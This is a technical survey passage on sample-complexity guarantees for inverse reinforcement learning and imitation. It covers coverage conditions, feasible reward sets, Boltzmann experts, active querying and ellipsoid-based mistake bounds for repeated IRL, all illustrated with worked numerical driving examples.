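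Labelling every state takes a lot of a person's time. The person can save time by letting the learner act and demonstrating only after an error, but the data then depend on which errors the learner makes.

Suppose tasks are drawn independently, 90% of type A and 10% of type B, and the learner errs on 1% of A tasks and 50% of B tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, it errs on average on 9 of type A and 50 of type B, so about 85% of the demonstrations concern type B, although only 10% of the tasks do. If the learner's error rate on type B falls to 5%, the averages become 9 and 5, and type B's share of new demonstrations drops to 36%.

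This shift distorts any average taken over the demonstrations. If a feature averages 0.2 in type A and 0.8 in type B, its average over all tasks is 0.26, but its average over the demonstrations is 0.71 at first and 0.41 later. An analyst who waits for 1,199 demonstrations and applies the earlier calculation gets a precise estimate of the average over the demonstrations rather than the average over all tasks.

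Dividing each demonstration's weight by the learner's error rate on that type of task would restore the right proportions, since 9/0.01 = 900 and 50/0.5 = 100. But the analyst would have to know those rates, which change as the learner improves. If the learner never errs on a type, there are no demonstrations of it to reweight.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for a human in a series of tasks. The human demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The sequence of tasks may be arbitrary, and the paper bounds the total number of errors instead of estimating averages over a population of tasks.

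Sometimes the human can show only a single drive. Amin and colleagues give two reasons not to start it at the beginning of the task. The first is selection bias. Suppose the motorway is open on half of all days, when a perfect drive is worth 10, and closed on the others, when every drive is worth 0. The agent errs only when the motorway is open, and its drive is then worth 8. Every drive that the human corrects is therefore worth 8, but a human who starts again from the beginning may find the motorway closed, and so averages only 5. A learner who assumes that the correction is better than the drive it corrects would draw a false conclusion about the reward.

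The second reason is that the human may never reach the state where the agent went wrong. If the agent swerves at a fallen tree, a new demonstration probably won't include one.

Amin and colleagues therefore have the human take over in the very state where the agent erred. An action counts as an error if its value is more than ε below that of the best action, even with perfect behaviour afterwards. The agent's policy is then also more than ε worse than the best policy from that state, so the analysis can treat the state as the start of a new task. The state can depend on what the agent has learned so far because the analysis already lets an adversary choose the starting states. A proof that assumed a fixed distribution of starting states would not hold here.

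A single demonstration still depends partly on chance, so the algorithm averages a batch of errors before each update. A demonstration needs only ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is 48 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, because discounting makes later steps negligible.

Starting each demonstration at the point of error makes it relevant to the mistake, but 85% of the demonstrations still concern type B. The method is also demanding for the human, who has to judge every action and continue from wherever the agent has ended up, which may be impossible if, for example, the car is already in a ditch.

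### A partner who responds to the learner

The learner's influence over the states can also help. On the two-lane road, drivers with rewards A and B behaved identically until roadworks swapped the two actions in the left lane. A learner who could arrange such a swap could tell the two rewards apart with just one more drive.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this kind of influence. In each episode the learner commits to a policy, and a partner who knows their shared reward sees the policy and responds. In one experiment, the learner unlocks two doors of a maze cell at each step, and the partner moves a cart towards rewards that the learner cannot see. Each policy creates a different maze, and the partner's route through it is a new demonstration. Within a few episodes, the learner's loss per episode fell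 well below that of a learner who had observed the partner in only one maze.

How much the learner can find out about the partner's reward depends on how much control it has over the transitions. If its policies can produce any transition law and the partner responds optimally, the learner can commit to a policy for which the partner's response determines the reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant. Which policy works depends on the unknown reward, so this does not identify the reward in one episode, but the learner can check any given candidate reward in one episode. If the learner's actions do not affect the transitions, it sees the partner in the same environment every time, and the usual ambiguity about the reward remains.

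The partner cannot be an arbitrary demonstrator, because if it could respond in any way, every response would be compatible with every reward, and influence over the maze would not help. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the partner responds either optimally or according to a Boltzmann model. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value and β measures how reliably the partner picks better actions. With β = 10, the partner chooses an action worth 0.1 more than its only alternative about 73% of the time. The learner can estimate β along with the reward, but it has to assume the form of the model.

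They prove that the learner's average regret tends to zero when the partner is optimal and breaks ties at random. The result requires that the partner's response can show a reward to be wrong whenever that reward would lead the pair to act badly. It gives no convergence rate and therefore no sample size, and they leave finite bounds on regret open.

Amin and colleagues give the agent still more control by letting it design the tasks. In each state, the human can stay or move to a reference state with reward 0, and the agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The human's choice shows whether the state's unknown reward is above or below a threshold the agent has set. If each demonstration covers every state, it halves the remaining range of possible rewards for each one, so seven demonstrations are enough to locate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. The tasks depend entirely on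 what the agent has already learned, but the human must behave optimally in all of them.

### An expert whom the learner cannot copy

Several of these results assume that some policy available to the learner behaves like the expert. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, a human driver can read a police officer's hand signals at a junction, but a car's software may not be able to. The field calls this misspecification, and recent work shows that it causes compounding errors even in methods that otherwise avoid them.

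*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers independent recordings of an expert acting alone. Error is the squared Hellinger distance between the probabilities that two policies assign to whole trajectories. Choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability can produce an error H times that of the best available policy, up to a constant, where H is the number of steps. In the worst case, this ratio has no finite bound. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even one that queries the expert in the learner's states, has a worst-case ratio at least proportional to H. A different estimator keeps the ratio constant for tasks of any length, so the recordings contain enough information to do this, but the estimator is impractical to compute.

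Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give a finite-sample guarantee for the value lost relative to the expert. Their learner knows the transition law and picks, from a finite class, a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's. With N expert samples, the loss is at most

(3/(1 − γ)) × D + a term that shrinks as 1/√N,

where D is the smallest distance between the expert's occupancy and that of any available policy, summed over states and actions. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.02, the first part is 0.6, and no amount of data reduces it. The guarantee is therefore for a stated error above a floor, and someone who needs an error below 0.6 cannot get it from this theorem.

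The algorithm compares every pair of policies, which is 499,500 comparisons for a class of 1,000 and far too many for neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a proof that, without further structure, some problems require a number of queries exponential in H, even if the expert can report the exact value of any action. The number of recordings needed remains moderate, so "infeasible" here refers to interaction and computation.

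To get a practical method, they restart the learner from states in the expert's recordings and let it improve its policy from there. This works if, whatever the reward, the available policies can achieve nearly as large an improvement in those states as unrestricted actions could. But the learner may be unable to reach some of the expert's states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. They therefore recommend adding restart states from less skilled demonstrations that the learner could reproduce.

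The main bound for this method includes the term H√(ln|𝓡|/n), where 𝓡 is the class of rewards and n is the number of rounds the algorithm runs. The theorem assumes unlimited expert data, so this term doesn't show how many demonstrations are needed. A separate analysis covers finite data.

### The fallen tree with the learner at the wheel

The standard proof fails when the learner's actions are carried out, but this does not by itself create two rewards that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose the learner drives and the expert labels every state it reaches. If the policy that drove during labeling is also the one deployed, the fallen tree is as common in deployment as in the data. The counterexample then gives no impossibility result for the value lost in deployment, just as when the expert's recordings matched deployment.

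The counterexample still applies to recovering the reward itself. The rare state makes that bound infeasible whether the expert's actions or someone else's are carried out.

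## Adding an assumption that restores a sample bound

The fallen tree rules out a sample bound because it can be arbitrarily rare in the data and still count fully toward the error. An assumption can remove this obstacle by limiting how rare a situation is or by letting the learner ask about it. Changing the error measure so that a situation counts only as much as the data can support can also remove it. All the results in this section assume an environment with fixed laws, and their data are either independent recordings or answers to queries the learner chose, so none of them covers an arbitrary sequence.

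### Independent drives by an optimal expert

Suppose the recordings are independent drives by the expert, and the learner will drive on the same roads. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the reward to be a weighted sum of d known features. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and no feature exceeds R in absolute value. The expert must be optimal for some reward in this class. The learner knows the transition law, any safety constraints, and the regulariser f, a term in the objective that typically favours some randomness in the policy. The number of drives N and the last step T of each drive are then, rounded up,

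N = (32R²/ε²) × ln(2d/δ) and T = ln(ε/(8R)) / ln γ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's regularised value under the expert's reward is within ε of the expert's, on the per-step scale. Because the learner is given the transition dynamics, it can compute the occupancy of its own policy, so the bound covers the states that policy reaches.

With ten features, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 76,691 drives of 50 steps. In the earlier calculation, 1,199 drives were enough to estimate ten averages to within 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives the larger figure if the features range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies the number of drives by 4, and if the averages must be accurate to within ε/4 instead of ε, which multiplies it by 16.

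The finer accuracy is necessary because the sampling error enters twice. Suppose that for every reward in the class, the recorded average is within η of the expert's true average. The learner looks for the policy that minimizes the worst-case gap to the recordings plus f. The expert's own policy is a candidate and its gap is at most η, so the learner's choice cannot score worse than that. Replacing the recorded averages with the true ones adds another η, which makes 2η. Cutting the drives off after T steps uses up part of the remaining tolerance.

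As stated, the theorem assumes only that the expert is optimal for a reward in the class, but it also needs f to be strictly convex, so that each reward has a single optimal policy. The two-lane road with no regulariser and one feature, "is on the right", shows why. The driver's true average is 0.9, but the recordings stop after finitely many steps, so the recorded average is slightly lower. The learner's optimisation problem then has only one solution, a weight of zero. Every policy is optimal for a reward of zero, including one that stays on the left forever and loses 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that such trivial solutions can arise without strict convexity. Entropy regularisation, their main example, rules them out.

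If f is entropy regularisation with weight λ, the theorem also bounds the distance between the two policies. The total difference between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √(2ε/λ). For λ = 1 and ε = 0.05 this is 0.32. Reducing it to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005 and about 7.7 million drives. The 1/n rate in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is consistent with these figures because it applies to Kullback–Leibler risk. Pinsker's inequality converts it to a value error of order 1/√n, the same rate as here.

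A separate test shows whether the reward itself is recoverable, given perfect knowledge of the policy. The analyst combines two sets of columns in one matrix. The first set contains the features, and the second contains the columns that generate potential shaping and the costs of any safety constraints. If the rank of the combined matrix equals the sum of the ranks of the two sets, no combination of features can reproduce a shaping term or a constraint, and the behaviour determines the reward. The test needs the transition law but no demonstrations. On the two-lane road, the single feature "is on the right" has rank 1, the shaping columns have rank 2 and the combined matrix has rank 3, so the test succeeds. Adding the feature "is on the left" makes the test fail, because the two features sum to a constant. This failure is harmless, since adding a constant to the reward changes no choices.

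If the true reward is outside the class, the learned policy's feature averages will generally keep differing from the expert's, no matter how many drives the analyst adds. An overlooked constraint is harder to notice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, which we can read as two roads. A driver whose rewards are 0 and 2 would take the better road 88% of the time, but a quota limits this to 75%. An analyst who ignores the quota infers a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 between the rewards instead of 2. The analyst's predictions are perfect while the quota lasts, so the mistake can't be detected from recordings made under it. When the quota ends, the analyst still predicts 75%, but the driver takes the better road 88% of the time.

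### Free queries of any state

Arbitrary coverage stops being a problem if the learner can query any state, action and step, and receive a sample of the next state together with the expert's action. Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound for estimating the feasible reward set in this setting. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of queries is of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S).

The error is the largest difference in reward at any state, action and step, so rare states count as much as common ones.

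This expression omits constants. The theorem itself, for a known expert policy and transition laws that may change from step to step, gives an expected number of queries of at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5),

provided that δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 8.7 million queries. Without the constants, the same numbers give 42 billion. Metelli and colleagues also prove that querying every state, action and step equally often matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but their upper bound for this example is about 3.9 trillion. Somebody planning a budget therefore knows only that the hardest problem of this size needs between 8.7 million and 3.9 trillion queries.

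The H³ comes from small differences in where actions lead. In one of the hard examples, nearly every action in a certain state leads with equal probability to a good or a bad state, where the agent then stays. One action may slightly raise the chance of the good state. With about H steps to go, raising that chance by ε/H changes the expected return by about ε, which is enough to alter which rewards make the expert optimal. Detecting such a change takes about H²/ε² samples, and the learner has to check A actions in S states at each of H steps. The additional S appears because the feasible set contains rewards that favour any pattern of next states, so the learner needs the whole distribution of next states rather than a single average.

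When the expert's policy is unknown, the learner also needs a lower limit on the probabilities of the expert's actions, as the earlier section showed. Restricting the rewards can also remove the sample bound, even though it seems to make the problem easier. Many IRL methods assume that rewards depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show that under this restriction, a tiny change in the transition law can make the feasible set change abruptly.

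In their example, a driver at a road junction always turns left, which leads to the coast with probability 0.5 + x and inland otherwise. Turning right leads to either with equal probability. If x is positive, the driver must like the coast at least as much as the inland road, and if x is negative, the reverse holds. The two feasible sets are at least 1 apart however close x is to 0. The number of queries needed to find the sign of x grows as 1/x², so no n fixed in advance is enough for every x. If rewards may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for turning left explains the choice in both cases, and the two sets nearly coincide. A bound for state-only rewards therefore needs an extra condition, such as a lower limit on |x|.

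### How well the recordings cover a policy

Without free queries, a sample bound has to say how well the recordings cover the situations that matter. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* uses a quantity called concentrability. A behaviour policy generates the recordings, and the analyst wants a guarantee for a chosen evaluation policy. Let d_b and d_eval be the probabilities that these policies visit a given state and take a given action at a given step. The condition is

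(1/(HS)) × Σ d_eval/d_b ≤ C,

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, and 0/0 counts as 0.

In an example with two roads and two steps, every drive starts on the main road. At step 1 the driver either stays or turns off onto a mountain road, and at step 2 the driver continues. The evaluation policy always turns off, while the recorded drivers do so with probability q. Only two ratios are non-zero, one for turning off and one for continuing on the mountain road, and each is 1/q. Concentrability is therefore (2/q)/4 = 1/(2q). It is 1 when half the recorded drivers turn off, 10 when one in 20 does, 100 when one in 200 does, and infinite when none do.

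Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of recordings that the paper proves sufficient is

H⁴SC ln 𝒩 / ε² + H²SC / (Δε).

Here ln 𝒩 measures the size of the set of rewards and is at most about S. The second term depends on Δ, the expert's smallest non-zero action probability, unless the labels are yes-or-no. The paper also proves that, for any C ≥ 1, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least a constant times H²SC × min(S, A)/ε² recordings, so growth in proportion to C is unavoidable. If the share of drivers who turn off falls from one in 20 to one in 200, the analyst needs about ten times as many recordings. Under arbitrary coverage, C has no upper limit, so no sample bound exists.

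The guarantee bounds the error in values, not in individual reward entries. Each feasible reward comes from choosing a value for each state and a penalty for each action the expert never takes. The reward for an action is the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus any penalty. The learner doesn't know the transition law or exactly which actions the expert takes, so it constructs rewards from estimates of both. For every choice of values and penalties, the evaluation policy's values under the estimated and true rewards differ by at most ε on average over the states that policy visits.

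This would not be enough for planning, because a planner can choose a policy that the recordings hardly cover and whose estimated reward is much too high. The algorithm therefore subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, with a larger margin where there are fewer recordings. With high probability, no estimated reward then exceeds the true one, so every policy is at least as good as estimated. When the evaluation policy is optimal under the true reward, an exact planner loses at most ε.

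Checking concentrability requires the visit probabilities of both policies. In the example, if 50 of 1,000 independent drives turn off, q is above 0.038 with 95% confidence and C is below 14. If none do, the recordings give no upper bound on C. The algorithm's output also shows where data are missing, because the margin reaches its maximum, of order H, in places the recordings don't cover. A planner that uses the reward then tends to avoid those places even if they are good.

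A learner who can explore and receives the expert's feedback while doing so does not need a concentrability condition. In the main term of the paper's bound for this case, the number of actions A replaces C, and the guarantee holds for all policies at once. But the theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, up to a constant. For ten steps, two states and two actions, that is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. The bound therefore describes how the number of samples grows as ε tends to zero, but it can't be used to choose a sample size at ordinary accuracies.

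### Rewards that the recordings can certify

Lazzati and colleagues criticise the concentrability approach because, under partial coverage, the rewards it recovers make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. They instead estimate the inner and outer sets described earlier, for which uncovered actions cause no error. This still requires the expert to be deterministic and the behaviour policy to take the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert visits.

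For their first algorithm, the sufficient number of behavioural recordings is, up to logarithmic factors,

(H³Z ln(1/δ)/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S_max) + ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ρ_min)).

Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy can reach, S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and ρ_min is its smallest non-zero visit probability. The second term ensures that the data include everything the behaviour policy can reach. Like d_min earlier, ρ_min needs a lower limit, so this bound doesn't hold for arbitrary coverage either.

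With limited data, the first algorithm's estimate of the inner set may contain rewards under which the expert is not optimal. Lazzati and colleagues' second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this by building both sets from every transition law consistent with the recordings at the chosen confidence level, instead of only those that match the recorded frequencies exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates, so every reward in the estimated inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, even if that set is much smaller than it would be with more data.

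This property adds a term proportional to H⁶/(ρε²), where ρ is the behaviour policy's smallest probability of visiting any part of the expert's route. For H = 10, Z = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the added term is about 100 times the main term, ignoring constants.

PIRLO classifies any candidate reward as fitting the expert, not fitting, or undecidable from the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues used it this way to check some human-readable rewards against highway driving data. When coverage is poor, PIRLO leaves many rewards undecided, which is much safer than classifying them wrongly.

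If the only recordings are the expert's own, the certified rewards are of limited use. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set must then give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. For example, a driver might pay a toll to arrive earlier, with no recording of where the free road leads. A reward that penalises the toll and favours early arrival may be correct, but it cannot be certified from the recordings, because the free road might be just as fast. The only rewards that can be certified are those that rate the toll road at least as highly as the free road at the junction itself. A planner with such a reward does little more than copy the expert. Recordings of the free road can solve this problem, as long as it leads somewhere different from the toll road.

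### A score for each reward

As shown earlier, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows with the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* avoids this by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a reward fits with a score called non-compatibility. For a reward r it is

J\*(r) − J_E(r),

where J\*(r) is the best value any policy can achieve under r and J_E(r) is the expert's value under r. Feasible rewards score 0.

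In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the expert brakes in all but one, where it swerves, so a reward of 1 for braking is not feasible. If all states are equally likely, the best policy earns 1 and the expert earns 0.999, so the reward's non-compatibility is only 0.001. A learner who has never seen the unusual state misjudges this value by only 0.001. Because the error now depends on how often the state occurs, the learner no longer needs to query every state.

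The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates J_E(r) from the expert's recordings and J\*(r) from its own exploration, and subtracts one from the other. For linear Markov decision processes with d known features, it estimates the score of every reward to within ε with about

H³d ln(1/δ)/ε² expert recordings and H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With H = 10, d = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these expressions come to 6 million recordings and 4.6 billion episodes. Both are large, but they are the same for a thousand states and for a continuum. The paper also proves that for a finite number of states without linear structure, the algorithm's use of exploratory episodes is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

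The guarantee covers only a reward's non-compatibility score, and does not limit the loss of a policy planned with a low-scoring reward. Even a reward of zero everywhere has a perfect score. In the paper's example, an expert chooses between a muffin worth 1, a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1, and takes the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake has a non-compatibility of 0.01, which seems fair for such a small mistake. But a candidate with 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, and a planner with this reward chooses the soup and loses 2 under the true reward.

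The paper acknowledges that linear Markov decision processes are too restrictive for many real applications. One easily checked sign of a wrong model is an estimated non-compatibility below −ε. Non-compatibility is never negative, so if the assumptions hold, such an estimate occurs with probability at most δ. Getting one is good reason to distrust the features, the exploration or the recordings.

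### Choosing where to ask

Full recordings of rare situations take a long time to collect if the analyst has to wait for those situations to occur. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues let the learner choose the state in which each demonstration starts. The expert then acts from that state for a while, which is more natural for a driver in a simulator than labelling isolated snapshots. The learner knows the transition law and starts with a prior distribution over rewards.

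The expert follows the Boltzmann model described earlier, with a known β, so it can be imperfect but not arbitrary. Bajgar and colleagues note that earlier sample bounds for IRL assumed a perfectly rational expert, which needs to show its choice in each state only once. A Boltzmann expert can require far more demonstrations. If one of two actions is better by 0.01 and β = 10, the expert picks the better action 52.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 choices are then enough to identify the better action by majority with 95% confidence.

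The learner can ignore small enough differences in value between actions. Bajgar and colleagues count an action as approximately correct if its value is at most (1 − γ)ε below the best action's, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01. Their selection rule, PAC-EIG, sorts each action into one of three classes: no better than the learner's current choice, better by no more than the threshold, or better by more than the threshold. It then chooses the starting state whose demonstration has the highest expected information gain about this classification.

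Once it is clear that an action should be avoided, information about how bad it is doesn't help the learner. For an analyst who wants the reward itself, Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule that does target this information.

Earlier selection rules could waste queries. One rule, from 2023, starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. If two lanes are equally good, a Boltzmann expert always chooses between them at random, so the rule may keep selecting that starting point forever. Another rule picks the starting state from which the learner risks the greatest loss, although the mistake that causes the loss may happen much later in the drive. Bajgar and colleagues report gridworld experiments in which their methods compared well with the earlier rules. In one illustrative world, the learner knows where the mud, water and lava are but not how much the expert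 minds each.

Their guarantee differs from the (ε, δ) statement used so far. It requires that, given the demonstrations, the posterior probability of a regret below ε is at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the rewards that are plausible after seeing the data, so it depends on the prior. The theory also bounds only the expected number of demonstrations. By Markov's inequality, 20 times that expected number is enough with a probability of at least 95%.

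The proof first finds a state where a demonstration would be useful. A policy's regret is the discounted sum of the values it gives up at each step, so it is at most the largest such value divided by 1 − γ. If the regret exceeds ε, the policy therefore gives up more than (1 − γ)ε in at least one state. If no policy meets the posterior requirement, then for every policy the probabilities of a loss this large in each state add up to at least δ, so the probability is at least δ/S in at least one of the S states. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, that is only 0.0005. The proof then uses the uncertainty in such a state to show that further demonstrations are informative, and so to bound their expected number.

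An incorrect β can make the posterior confidently wrong. Suppose the learner assumes β = 10 when the true value is 5. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the expert chooses the better one 62% of the time, and the learner infers a difference of only 0.05. It may then accept a mistake as tolerable. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot correct this, because the choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value. An analyst can check β by observing the expert in a few situations where the difference in value is known.

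### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drives by an expert who is optimal for a bounded linear reward, with a known transition law and a strictly convex regulariser | Regularised value within ε of the expert's, after (32R²/ε²) × ln(2d/δ) drives | Repeated drives, a reward outside the class, or an overlooked constraint |
| Free queries of any state, action and step | Feasible set within ε, after about (H³SA/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S) queries if the expert's policy is known | Expert actions of unknown, tiny probability, or rewards restricted to depend on the state alone |
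| Concentrability of at most C | Evaluation policy's value within ε under every estimated reward, with a number of recordings proportional to C | Places that the evaluation policy visits and the recordings almost never include |
| A behaviour policy that includes the expert's actions, and a lower limit on visit probabilities | Inner and outer sets within ε, and with PIRLO a feasible set that lies between them | Visit probabilities with no lower limit; with the expert's recordings alone, certified rewards only favour copying |
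| Linear structure with d known features, and freedom to explore | Every reward's non-compatibility within ε, whatever the number of states | Features that do not describe the environment, or use of the score as a limit on true loss |
| A Boltzmann expert with known β, a known transition law, a prior, and a choice of starting states | Posterior probability of at least 1 − δ that regret is below ε, with a bound on the expected number of demonstrations | A wrong β or a misleading prior |

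## Bounding the number of mistakes when tasks are arbitrary

An arbitrary sequence of tasks has no fixed source of data, so none of the conditions in the table help. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. They prove that the number of mistakes stays below a bound computable in advance, for any sequence of tasks, however long. But the human must behave optimally for the same underlying reward in every task.

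### The protocol

The human has a reward θ\* that stays the same across tasks, such as a reward for courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. Each task adds a reward R, such as a bonus for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, and the agent knows R. The human wants the agent to maximise θ\* + R. An agent that maximised R alone might park neatly but block in the neighbouring cars.

Each round has three steps:

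1. "Nature", which stands for whatever produces the tasks, picks the starting states, the transition law and R. For the purpose of the proof, it may know everything the agent has done and try to make it fail.
2. The agent sees the whole task except θ\* and proposes a policy.
3. The human compares the policy's value with that of the best policy. If the shortfall is at most ε, the human demonstrates nothing. If it exceeds ε, the round counts as a mistake and the human demonstrates an optimal policy.

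The reward θ\* depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. Values are on the per-step scale, so with γ = 0.9 a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a total discounted loss of 1. Adding a constant to θ\* never changes which policies are optimal, so Amin and colleagues set the reward of one reference state to 0. This leaves d unknowns, one fewer than the number of states. They prove that this constant is the only ambiguity that no task could resolve. A suitable task can reveal even the scale of θ\*, because doubling θ\* changes how it trades off against R.

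### A toll on the right-hand lane

On the two-lane road, let the left lane be the reference state and suppose the right lane is worth 0.9 per step to the driver. The agent knows only that this value lies between −1 and 1. The toll per step in the right lane varies from task to task. Switching to the right lane immediately gives it an occupancy of 0.9, so a wrong choice loses 0.9 times the gap between the toll and the lane's true value.

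The agent starts with the midpoint, 0, as its estimate. If the toll is 0.3, it stays on the left, while the driver would have switched. The loss of 0.54 exceeds ε = 0.1, so this counts as a mistake and the driver demonstrates. The agent discards all values below its estimate, which leaves the range from 0 to 1 and a new estimate of 0.5. At a toll of 0.6 it makes another mistake and raises its estimate to 0.75. At a toll of 0.8 it chooses wrongly again, but the loss of 0.09 is below ε, so the driver doesn't demonstrate and the estimate stays at 0.75. A toll of 0.76 leads to one more mistake and an estimate of 0.875. From then on, no toll can make the agent lose more than about 0.02.

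### Cutting an ellipsoid in half

With more than one unknown, the range becomes a region in d dimensions. Let x be the list of occupancies of the agent's policy in the d states, and x\* the same list for the demonstrated policy. Writing u · v for the sum of the products of matching entries, the loss is

(θ\* + R) · (x\* − x).

Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a point x from a set. The set can be very large, since 100 states with three actions each allow 3¹⁰⁰ policies, but the mistake bound depends only on d. The human also needs to reveal only x\*, not what they would do in states they never reach.

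The algorithm of Amin and colleagues keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards, starting with the ball of radius √d, the smallest ball containing every reward with entries between −1 and 1. In each task it proposes the best policy for the reward c + R, where c is the ellipsoid's centre. (The printed pseudocode omits R here, but the proof includes it.) If the human is satisfied, nothing changes. After a mistake, the algorithm sets v = x\* − x and keeps only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · v ≥ 0. It then finds the smallest ellipsoid containing this half and uses its centre as the next estimate.

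Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, write out this last step. A matrix Q describes the ellipsoid's shape. With g = Qv/√(vᵀQv), the new centre and matrix are, for d of at least 2,

c + g/(d + 1) and (d²/(d² − 1)) × (Q − (2/(d + 1)) ggᵀ).

In two dimensions the algorithm starts with a circle of radius 1.41. If the first mistake shows that the first coordinate is positive, the new ellipse has its centre at (0.47, 0) and half-widths of 0.94 and 1.63. Its area is 77% of the circle's.

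### Why the mistakes run out

A mistake means that

(θ\* + R) · v > ε.

The agent proposed x because it was the best choice for c + R, so

(c + R) · v ≤ 0.

Subtracting removes the task's own reward and leaves

(θ\* − c) · v > ε.

The true reward is therefore in the half that the algorithm keeps, and so is everything close to it. Any reward θ that the cut discards has (θ − c) · v < 0, which gives (θ\* − θ) · v > ε. The absolute values of the entries of v add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ\* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. (The printed proof has θ + c in this step, but the derivation needs θ − c.)

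No cut can remove a permitted reward that is within ε/2 of θ\* in every entry. These rewards always contain a ball of radius ε/4, even when θ\* lies in a corner of the permitted range. Meanwhile, a standard result about ellipsoids shows that each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). Since the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, the starting volume is (4√d/ε)^d times that of the small ball. After M mistakes, therefore,

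M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), or M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 60 × ln 89.4 ≈ 269.6, so the agent makes at most 269 mistakes. The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound has no δ and holds for every sequence of tasks.

Halving the tolerance raises the bound on mistakes only to 311, but doubling d raises it to 1,064. In the earlier calculation with ten averages, by contrast, tightening the tolerance raised the result a lot and adding features raised it only a little.

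The bound of 269 is somewhat loose. Using the exact shrinkage factor for five dimensions, 0.904, and the full volume of the surviving region lowers it to 205.

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features instead, the same proof applies, and the number of states no longer matters. But Amin and colleagues divide the feature averages by d to keep the entries of x small enough. This also divides the loss by d, so with five features, a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.02 and the bound rises to 366.

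### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, randomised or not, can make fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, nature draws each entry of θ\* at random between −1 and 1. Each task offers a choice between the reference state and one other state, so the agent only has to decide whether that other state's total reward is positive. Nature cycles through the d states, each time choosing R so that the agent's remaining uncertainty about the total reward is centred on zero. For example, once the agent knows that an entry is positive, nature sets R to −0.5 for that state.

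The agent can then only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each pass through the states roughly halves the remaining ranges, until they are too short for a wrong guess to cause a loss of more than ε. The proof gives at least d/4 expected mistakes in each of about log₂(2/(5ε)) passes. With d = 5, the lower bound is 2.5 mistakes for ε = 0.1 and 10 for ε = 0.001, far below the upper bounds of 269 and 545.

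Part of this gap comes from using ellipsoids. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) study a related problem in which the learner sees the best action in every round, and cut through a region's centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, such a cut removes at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the volume of a convex region. If the agent keeps the exact region left by its cuts and uses the centre of gravity as its estimate, the rest of the proof above still works. The upper bound becomes d ln(4/ε)/0.459, which is 40 for the example and has the same order as the lower bound. However, centres of gravity are hard to compute in many dimensions.

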